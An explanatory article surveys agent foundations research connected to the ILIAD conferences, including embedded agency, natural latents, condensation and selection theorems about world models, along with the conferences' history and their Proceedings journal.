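# Agent foundations research at the ILIAD conferences

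## The ILIAD conferences and their agent foundations researchers

ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It began in 2024 and takes place each summer in Berkeley, California. One of its strands is agent foundations, which seeks mathematical accounts of agents, particularly how they form concepts, hold beliefs, make decisions and cooperate. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, whether a person, a company or a computer program.

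Much of the early work on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and drew on decision theory and logic. The term has since widened. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between three researchers, uses it for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment in general. When ILIAD announced its first conference, it added theoretical economics, game theory and Bayesian epistemology (the study of how to hold beliefs in degrees and revise them on evidence) to the list of tools.

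One of the three argued briefly for the research. The speaker said that most accounts of how a misaligned AI would do harm involve an agent pursuing goals that nobody wanted it to pursue. The existing mathematics of agents does little to help people understand or prevent this, the speaker argued, and better mathematics looks attainable. The speaker granted that this last claim is the controversial one, and supported it mainly by saying that few people had yet tried. That is a reason to try, but only weak evidence that the work will succeed.

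Researchers also disagree about how closely agent foundations should be tied to alignment. A participant in the dialogue had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency that they could not connect to any risk from AI. A commenter replied by comparing the field to climate science, which people may enter to reduce the harm from climate change, although their daily work is to find out how the climate behaves. On this view, agent foundations researchers should study what goals are and how stable they are, and leave it to neighbouring fields to work out what humans want and how to get an AI system to want it too.

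### Embedded agency

Most of the strand's questions concern embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her action is just another fact about that world. She is too small to store a detailed model of it. Because she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can alter herself, and parts of her can come to work against the rest.

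For Alexei there is a good theory already. It is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which picks its action at step $k$ by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that yields the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions $a$. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit of length $\ell(q)$. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums average over what the environment might send back, assuming the agent also chooses the best action at each later step. AIXI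 can consider every computable environment, but no computer can run AIXI itself, so the agent is larger than anything it has to think about. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and they want a theory that explains Emmy as well as AIXI explains Alexei.

They divide the task into four sub-problems, which they regard as overlapping views of a single one:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world and not an input to it.
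- Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, or becoming one by learning, that is more intelligent than the original agent and still serves its goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole.

A small example from decision theory gives an idea of how badly ordinary reasoning can fail here. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants money. It knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail. But let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I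 get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and suppose that $P$ has a proof. Given enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of $P$ is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove that much. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, now applies:

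$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Here $\Box$ means "it is provable that". If one can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then one can prove $P$. The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the five. More thinking time does not help, because the agent finds the bad proof by searching for a long time.

### Two terms from the theory of models

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities on evidence. For such a learner, realizability means that the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero. The assumption fails for a gambler who considers only coins with a fixed bias if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. It almost always fails for an embedded agent, because the agent cannot store even one complete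 hypothesis about its world.

Prediction survives this fairly well. Suppose a learner gives hypothesis $h$ the prior probability $\pi(h)$. Its probability for any evidence $e$ is then at least $\pi(h) \cdot h(e)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log P(e) \le -\log h(e) + \log \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

So the learner's total predictive loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis on its list by at most a fixed amount, even if the list doesn't contain the truth. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the learner's beliefs can swing between hypotheses forever, its probabilities can be miscalibrated, and it can misjudge causal structure. All known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as distinct from its predictions, assume realizability.

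A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain its observations but that cannot be observed directly. Demski's example in *Condensation* is the unknown bias of a coin, which explains the observed flips. *Condensation* introduces the researcher Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name. That theory and John Wentworth's work on natural latents are both theories of which latent variables a model should posit.

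### Three conferences at Lighthaven

All the ILIAD conferences have been held at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The first, called simply ILIAD, ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 and drew about 120 people, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025). The second, ODYSSEY, ran on 25–29 August 2025. For the third, AENEID, on 3–7 August 2026, the organisers planned for 150 to 200 people, according to ILIAD's *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*. Tickets are free, and the format is an unconference, in which participants propose and lead their own sessions.

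In 2024 the organisers also prepared five tracks for attendees who preferred a programme. Daniel Herrmann led the track on agent foundations. Jesse Hoogland led the one on singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry and statistical physics to study the loss landscape of neural networks, the surface that gives a network's error for every setting of its parameters. Paul Riechers led computational mechanics, a framework pioneered by the physicist James Crutchfield that describes complex systems by the information they store and process. Tom Everitt led causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent has an incentive to do. The topics for 2025 and 2026 also include safety by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot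 easily check.

The fifth track, Wentworth's "How It All Fits Together", covered where the field had come from and where it was going. Wentworth was pessimistic about the field's future. Four months after the conference, Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the hope of alignment research settling into a shared paradigm, and then moving much faster, was "basically dead".

### Who took part

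Evidence about participants comes from conference announcements, attendee lists and papers written for the conference. ILIAD announced speakers and track leads for 2024. For 2025, *Announcing ILIAD2: ODYSSEY*, by ILIAD (2025), has a short list of confirmed attendees, and the conference website has a longer one. Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* preserves a copy of that site, under a summary that wrongly describes the series as a meeting of defence officials. The table covers researchers whose work bears on agent foundations.

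| Researcher | ILIAD, 2024 | ODYSSEY, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Announced speaker | Listed attendee |
| John Wentworth | Announced speaker and track lead | Listed attendee |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Announced speaker | Not listed |
| Daniel Herrmann | Announced track lead | Reviewer of a conference paper |
| Abram Demski | Not listed | Author of a conference paper |
| Sam Eisenstat | Not listed | Author of a conference paper |
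| Andrew Critch | Not listed | Listed attendee |
| Richard Ngo | Not listed | Listed attendee |

Kosoy co-developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that does not assume realizability. Eisenstat wrote the original paper on condensation, and Demski's paper is about the conditions under which an agent does not want to change how it makes decisions.

These entries don't prove that a person attended. Announced speakers can cancel, and an author can submit a paper without attending, although ILIAD did invite authors whose papers were provisionally accepted to give featured talks at ODYSSEY. People marked "not listed" may also have attended, since the lists name between six and fourteen people at meetings of a hundred or more, where anyone present could lead a session. The AENEID announcement named no one.

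### The Proceedings

The organisers founded a conference journal, the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, because they thought that abstract and long-term alignment research lacked a good publication venue. Machine learning conferences favour near-term questions that experiments can settle. Much of the remaining work appears on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or circulates in private. According to ILIAD, this has created a divide between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics find alignment research sloppy and uninformed by earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The editors saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms and wanted the journal to connect the two communities.

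The first issue contained nine workshop papers. Its editors were satisfied with the general quality and with the number of submissions, which had been their main worry. They acknowledged that publication came more than eight months after the conference, when they thought it should have taken at most two. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The editors also said that they had little experience running peer review, found it hard to hold papers to one standard, and had other work that took priority.

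The second issue, which accompanied ODYSSEY, had different incentives. Reviewers earned $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The reviewer who wrote a "reviewer abstract", a public summary with caveats to be printed beside the author's own, earned another $100. The cost came to about $850 a paper. According to the organisers of Alignment journal, a planned successor that grew out of the experiment, authors and reviewers argued very little over these abstracts. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply after the conference.

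The abstracts are useful to outsiders because reviewers include reservations that authors tend to leave out. In the abstract for Demski's paper, *Communication & Trust*, Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track the year before, recommends the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. Herrmann also warns that the formalism is dense, the theorems need strong assumptions, and anyone hoping for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Other papers accepted for the same issue have little to do with agent foundations. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson wrote about when very wide, randomly initialised neural networks behave like random functions, and Aryeh Brill wrote about why general abilities might appear abruptly as models grow.

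The editors set the scope by asking whether a topic deserves study and whether another venue could review it substantially better. This keeps out most interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), which existing journals accept, but leaves plenty of room for agent foundations. When a reader asked whether just a taxonomy of definitions would qualify, the editors replied that they would love to see a paper that collected and compared the definitions of "agent" in the academic literature and on the Alignment Forum.

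### Smaller meetings

Iliad, the organisation that runs the series, also holds a much smaller meeting devoted to agent foundations alone. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) opened applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, on 2–6 March 2026. It was to be the third such meeting, and Iliad described its subject as "fundamental, mathematical research into agency". Demski attended the 2025 meeting and wrote in *Research Reflections* that colleagues who had long worked in different directions seemed, from about then, to be converging. Iliad also has a joint research residency with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into work on AI safety.

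## Shared concepts: natural latents and condensation

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds learning about the same world will tend to form the same concepts, because the structure of the world favours some concepts over others. The standard example is a gas in a box. As Wentworth (2025) explains in *The Plan*, each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, only a few quantities, such as the gas's total energy, number of molecules and volume, are useful for predicting its behaviour. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends almost entirely on the gas.

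Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis because of a plan for alignment, which is to look through an AI system's internal concepts for one that describes a good goal, then point the system's search at it. The plan fails if nothing in the system corresponds to a human concept. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, groups natural latents and condensation under one agenda and estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it.

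### When a concept is guaranteed to translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the hypothesis precise with two agents, Alice and Bob. Both give the same probabilities to two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they may explain them with different latent variables ("latents"), $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

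Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent to account fully for the connection between the observables. This is mediation:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Once the latent is given, neither observable carries any further news about the other. Redundancy is the condition that one can read the latent off from either observable alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

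A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas nearly does, because you can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are independent.

Their main theorem is that a latent $\Lambda$ that mediates determines any redundant latent $\Lambda'$. Roughly, information can pass between $X_1$ and $X_2$ only through $\Lambda$, and both of them contain $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda$ must contain it too. More precisely, given any value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So each value of $\Lambda$ fixes the value of $\Lambda'$.

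A natural latent is therefore sufficient for Alice's guarantee, because her latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's determines hers. It is also necessary. Bob is free to choose $\Lambda^B = X_1$, which mediates trivially because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally choose $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant.

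For an exact example, let $S$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let

$$X_1 = (S, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (S, N_2)$$

Both observables contain $S$, and given $S$, only the unrelated flips $N_1$ and $N_2$ remain, so $S$ is a natural latent. Bob's latent may contain extra information, but it must include $S$.

Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time share about 0.53 bits of information, meaning that knowing one saves 0.53 bits on average in recording the other. But all four combinations of values sometimes occur, so redundancy forces $f_1(0) = f_2(0) = f_1(1) = f_2(1)$. Only a constant is redundant, and a constant fails mediation because it doesn't explain why the bits agree. This pair therefore has no exact natural latent. In general, an exact natural latent exists only when some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$ and the observables are independent given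 its value, a condition that real data will rarely meet.

### Approximate natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version as well. Write $H(A \mid B)$ for the entropy of $A$ given $B$, the average number of bits needed to record $A$ when $B$ is available, and $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ for the information that the observables still share given $\Lambda$. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

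The terms on the right are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. If all three are small, $\Lambda$ almost determines $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorem with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains a shorter algebraic proof.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Let $\Lambda$ be the bias and $\Lambda'$ the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice and conclude that the bias determines the median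 to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately, as above, lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

The theorem assumes that the agents make identical predictions, and the approximation does not extend as easily to this assumption. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are strings of a million random bits. Alice thinks they are independent. Bob agrees, except that he thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the strings are copies of each other. Alice and Bob would rarely make different bets, but in Bob's model the strings share about 1,000 bits of information on average. A constant is therefore a natural latent in Alice's model but far from being one in Bob's. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* addresses this weakness and proves a loose bound for latents constructed in one particular way.

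### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the first version of their paper for the Proceedings of the 2024 conference, and it used a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent. Such a latent does not have to be a function of the observables, as long as $X_1$ and $X_2$ give the same information about it. For example, if one temperature determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples, seeing the mirror may tell you as much about the temperature as seeing the skin would, without telling you the exact temperature.

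Under this definition, attaching an unrelated coin flip to any stochastic natural latent gives another stochastic natural latent. Bob cannot work out Alice's coin flip, so the guarantee had to be weaker, and it needed an extra assumption about how the two agents' latents relate. In a preface to the online edition of the rewritten *Natural Latents*, the two researchers call their first version "mediocre" and mainly blame their use of this definition. The September 2025 rewrite uses deterministic natural latents, the kind defined above.

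In the exact case, the stricter definition excludes nothing important. The whole probability distribution of $\Lambda$ given $X_1$ can serve as the new latent. It is a function of $X_1$ and, by redundancy, also of $X_2$, and the coin flip drops out. The approximate case is much harder. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and that August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. But Harwood and Gillen (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after some 20 hours of working through the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew it. The translation theorems in the rewritten paper did not depend on that proof.

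Lorell settled the question in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published on 11 August 2026 after about a month of work with language models. The proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified, shows that for any two finite observables and any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a fixed constant $C$ times that of the stochastic one. Lorell's first value for $C$ was 1,771, which contributors have since reduced to 96. They have also shown that $C$ can't be lower than about 1.95, and one of them extended the result to any number of observables.

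A constant of 96 is still too large for most practical purposes, since a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits only guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.96 bits. Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5. The proof has also given little insight so far. Lorell declined to write it out in prose and hopes a simpler proof will explain why the problem was so hard.

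Wentworth regards natural latents as only a starting point. They help identify which information has to pass between parts of a system, but they do not determine how a mind should represent that information or what laws connect the high-level variables it finds. By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had turned most of their attention to these gaps.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat developed condensation and wrote it up for the 2025 conference. The aim is to organise information so that retrieving it takes as little effort as possible, however much storage that takes. Ordinary compression makes a body of data as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer a single question.

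In *Condensation*, Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Suppose the shelf has notebooks on fluid mechanics and on population dynamics, both of which use differential equations. If each contains its own chapter on the equations, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets that chapter twice. Putting the equations in a separate notebook with both tags avoids the duplication. Adding a third, unrelated tag to that notebook would make the clerk fetch it for visitors who don't need the equations.

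In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ and the notebooks are latents. Write $Y_A$ for the latent that contributes to exactly the given variables in the set $A$. The latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. The conditioned score for a set of questions $B$ is

$$\chi(B) = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \emptyset} H\big(Y_A \mid \text{all } Y_{A'} \text{ with } A' \supsetneq A\big)$$

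The sum covers every notebook that the clerk fetches. Each entropy is conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches every broader notebook, meaning one that has all the same tags and more, so the narrower notebook need not repeat information in the broader ones. The score is at least $H(X_B)$, the joint entropy of the answers, because the clerk must be able to reconstruct all the answers from the fetched notebooks. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this bound for every $B$.

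The earlier example with $X_1 = (S, N_1)$ and $X_2 = (S, N_2)$ has a perfect condensation. The table compares that condensation with two worse ways of storing the same three bits.

| Filing | Bits fetched for $X_1$ | Bits fetched for $X_2$ | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ tagged with both, $N_1$ and $N_2$ with one each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Each variable stored whole, nothing shared | 2 | 2 | 4 |
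| Everything in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower bound (joint entropy) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The two bits that agree 90% of the time have no perfect condensation, just as they have no natural latent. If one stores them separately, a visitor who asks about both reads 0.53 bits more than necessary. If one puts the first bit in a shared notebook and records under the second only whether the two disagree, a visitor who asks only about the second reads 0.47 bits more than necessary.

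The theory's central results concern agreement between condensations. Theorem 5.15 of Eisenstat's paper applies to two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set $A$, the latent $Y_A$ and all latents whose set of tags includes $A$ together determine the corresponding group of latents in the other condensation. Individual latents need not match. In the example, one could replace $N_1$ with a bit recording whether $N_1$ and $S$ differ. The scores would stay the same, and $S$ and the new bit would together contain the same information as $S$ and $N_1$. But without $S$, neither $N_1$ nor the new bit reveals the other.

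Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations, where some of a concept's information may be in neighbouring concepts. Eisenstat therefore compares a bundle in one condensation with a somewhat larger collection of latents in the other. The theorem puts an upper bound on how much of the bundle remains uncertain given the larger collection. The bound grows as the latents become harder to recover from the given variables, and as they depart from the independence pattern of a perfect condensation.

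Even so, good scores are a demanding requirement. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes a looser requirement called almost perfect condensation, in which a latent only has to be recoverable from a large enough group of the variables it contributes to. In one example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each given variable is the sum of two rolls from different dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but many sums together reveal the biases. Eisenstat argues that each latent in one such condensation can then be determined from a few latents in another, and that the latents match one to one if their sets of tags are different enough. Tag sets that different are hard to get for a picture of a tree, where the information about a branch is partly information about the whole tree.

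### How the two theories fit together

In March 2026, Jeremy Gillen and a co-author, Chiang, showed how to convert a natural latent into a condensation and vice versa. To convert a natural latent $\Lambda$, they tag it with every question and store each $X_i$ in full under its own tag. The result is a condensation with at most twice the error.

Going from a condensation to a natural latent is less direct. For any selection of the given variables, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together mediate between the selected variables. In general, this collection is only a weak natural latent, meaning it can be recovered from all but one of the selected variables together, but not from each alone. It is a natural latent in the usual sense if nearly all the shared information is in one latent that contributes to every selected variable.

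Three variables are enough to show the difference. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be independent fair bits, with

$$X_1 = (A, B), \qquad X_2 = (A, C), \qquad X_3 = (B, C)$$

Each pair of variables shares one bit, but all three have nothing in common, so there is no natural latent over the three. There is still a perfect condensation, which assigns each bit to the two variables that contain it. The collection $(A, B, C)$ is a weak natural latent, since any two of the variables determine it.

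Condensation can describe partial overlaps that a single natural latent cannot, but its guarantee is weaker. Two perfect condensations agree only bundle by bundle, whereas two natural latents over the same variables fully determine each other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement between condensations.

Demski thinks condensation has much the same goals and methods as Wentworth's theory, and sees it as the first real progress towards a general theory of how to organise data for use, which Demski had long wanted. *Condensation* also describes the theory's limits. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, its rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag looks artificial, and some data have no good condensation. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $X_3$ record whether they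 differ. Any two of these determine the third, but no two share any information, so no notebook can hold what they have in common.

Eisenstat and Wentworth disagree about what such theories are for. By Demski's account, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without supposing that any representation is the right one. But Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this view, since there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, when its conditions hold.

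### What both theories take for granted

Both theories assume that the agents already share the variables they want to explain. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) compares these variables to the readings of scientific instruments. If two agents agree that the readings exist, they will, under further assumptions, also share some abstract concepts. The assumption matters because an agent who divides the three coin flips of the earlier example into $(S, N_1)$ and $N_2$ has two independent variables and no reason to single out $S$. Neither theory explains why agents would divide the world in the same way.

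This is a serious gap for alignment. A critic of *The Plan* argues that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. If so, an AI system might lack the variables people use to form them, and the theorems would not apply. Robert Adragna, a fellow at the agent foundations group Dovetail, raises the opposite problem of too many concepts. A collection of dogs has a natural latent for dogs in general, but each smaller group of those dogs may have its own, and it is unclear which an AI system would learn. Condensation has a place for every such latent, but the number of places doubles with each added variable.

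The first experiments also show how much the choice of variables matters. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) used the conditioned score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, with the words at each position in a text as the given variables. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are active only occasionally. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, its features came 86% of the way to the score of the planted concepts themselves. On the openings of children's stories, it beat principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, which beat random features.

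The ranking of the methods changed when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. The autoencoder split the concept into many yes-or-no features and lost. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suspects that position in a passage was the wrong variable, and that grammatical units such as phrases might work better. The experiments did not test the agreement theorems. Kirchner suggests testing them by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their top concepts match.

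## What agents must contain: selection theorems, boundaries and logical uncertainty

Natural latents and condensation describe the concepts agents would share if they model the world. One question in John Wentworth's selection theorems programme is whether capable agents must model the world. A selection theorem is a result of the form "any agent that does well by criterion X must have internal property Y". The criterion might be reproduction for an animal, profit for a company or low loss for a neural network. Dovetail's list of posts, *Our Writings*, gives world models, general-purpose search and modularity as examples of the property.

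In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth asks what the "type signature" of an agent is. Programmers use this term for the kinds of data that something takes in and gives out. For example, theorists usually represent a goal by a utility function, but they disagree about its inputs. Some use the outcomes of bets, while others use states of the world or whole histories of states. Human goals seem to concern latent variables in people's own models, such as whether a friend is happy. A selection theorem could prove which inputs are correct.

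One obstacle is that different internal structures can produce the same behaviour. A lookup table that lists a response to every possible history can behave exactly like a planner without planning anything. Such tables grow quickly with the length of the history, and one that covers every sequence of 30 yes-or-no observations needs about a billion entries. A theorem that infers structure from behaviour therefore probably also needs to assume a limit on the agent's size.

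### The good regulator theorem

World models are the programme's main test case. The oldest attempt at a theorem about them is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator sees the state $S$ of a system and chooses a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator minimises the entropy of $Z$, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

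The proof supports a weaker claim than the title. Suppose that on cold days either a heater or a fireplace will bring a room to 20°C, and on hot days only a fan will. A regulator that uses the fan on hot days and tosses a coin between heater and fireplace on cold days always brings the room to 20°C, but its response is not a function of the state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the original theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", which excludes the coin-tosser.

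For the remaining regulators, the theorem shows that each state leads to one response, and Conant and Ashby count this mapping as a model of the system. But if the room stays at 20°C by itself, the best regulator does nothing in every state, so its "model" doesn't distinguish one state from another. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues follow Wentworth in making this objection and don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

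Virgo and colleagues keep the intuition but change what counts as a model. Their agent has an internal state $x$, and its environment has a state $y$. An observer decides which pairs $(x, y)$ are good, for example all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $K$ of good pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret the internal state $x$ as the belief that the environment is in one of the states

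$$\{\,y : (x, y) \in K\,\}$$

If the system starts in $K$, this belief is true, and it remains true at every later step because the system never leaves $K$. The result needs hardly any assumptions. It also covers the simple machines that artificial life researchers have built to do tasks without any apparent model, because the belief may be trivial. In the room that stays warm by itself, for example, the agent "believes" only that the environment is in some state. The belief also depends partly on the observer, since someone who chose a different $K$ would attribute different beliefs to the same machine.

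### What a general agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover the true dynamics of the environment, not just an interpretation, from an agent's choices if the agent can pursue enough different goals.

The environment has finitely many states, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and chooses without randomness. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and it can allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability.

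An experimenter can extract one transition probability by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require it to go to $s$, take action $a$, observe the outcome and return, $n$ times. The agent achieves the first goal if the outcome is $s'$ at most $r$ times, and the second if the outcome is $s'$ more than $r$ times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. The experimenter repeats this for every $r$ from 0 to $n$ and notes where the agent switches goals.

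Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten trials. "At most 2" has a 38% chance of coming true, and "at most 3" has a 65% chance. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than $r$" up to $r=2$ and switches at $r=3$. Someone who saw only this switch could infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. More trials narrow the range. For agents that are less than optimal, the switch is blurred, but the theorem still limits the error. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, then

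$$|\hat{p} - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is almost five times that probability, so the agent may know very little about that transition.

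Competence at every goal is a severe requirement, and Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The extraction method still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

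The result does not hold for myopic agents, which care only about the next state. They need to know which action is most likely to produce the state they want, but not how likely it is. They would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability.

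The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A table of responses to every goal and history would pass the test too, because anyone could work out the probabilities by querying it. So the theorem shows that the agent contains the information, but not how the agent organises it, which was a large part of Wentworth's original question.

### Randomness, memory and cause

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that act randomly, that do well only on average, or that see only part of their environment. The proof treats each test as a bet between two options. If an agent puts probability $w$ on the worse option, and the two options have chances of success $\tfrac{1}{2}+m$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}-m$, then its regret as a fraction of the best achievable success is

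$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

An agent with low regret can therefore rarely bet wrong, except where the odds are nearly even. To keep its regret low, it needs memory when the right bet depends on the past. Suppose the left option wins three times in four after one history and one time in four after another, equally common history. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after both, and its average regret is one third however it bets. Any agent with lower regret must remember which history it had.

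Nayebi's result requires an agent to make only the distinctions that help it bet well in the tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) weakens the original assumptions in another way and requires only goals that offer two alternatives.

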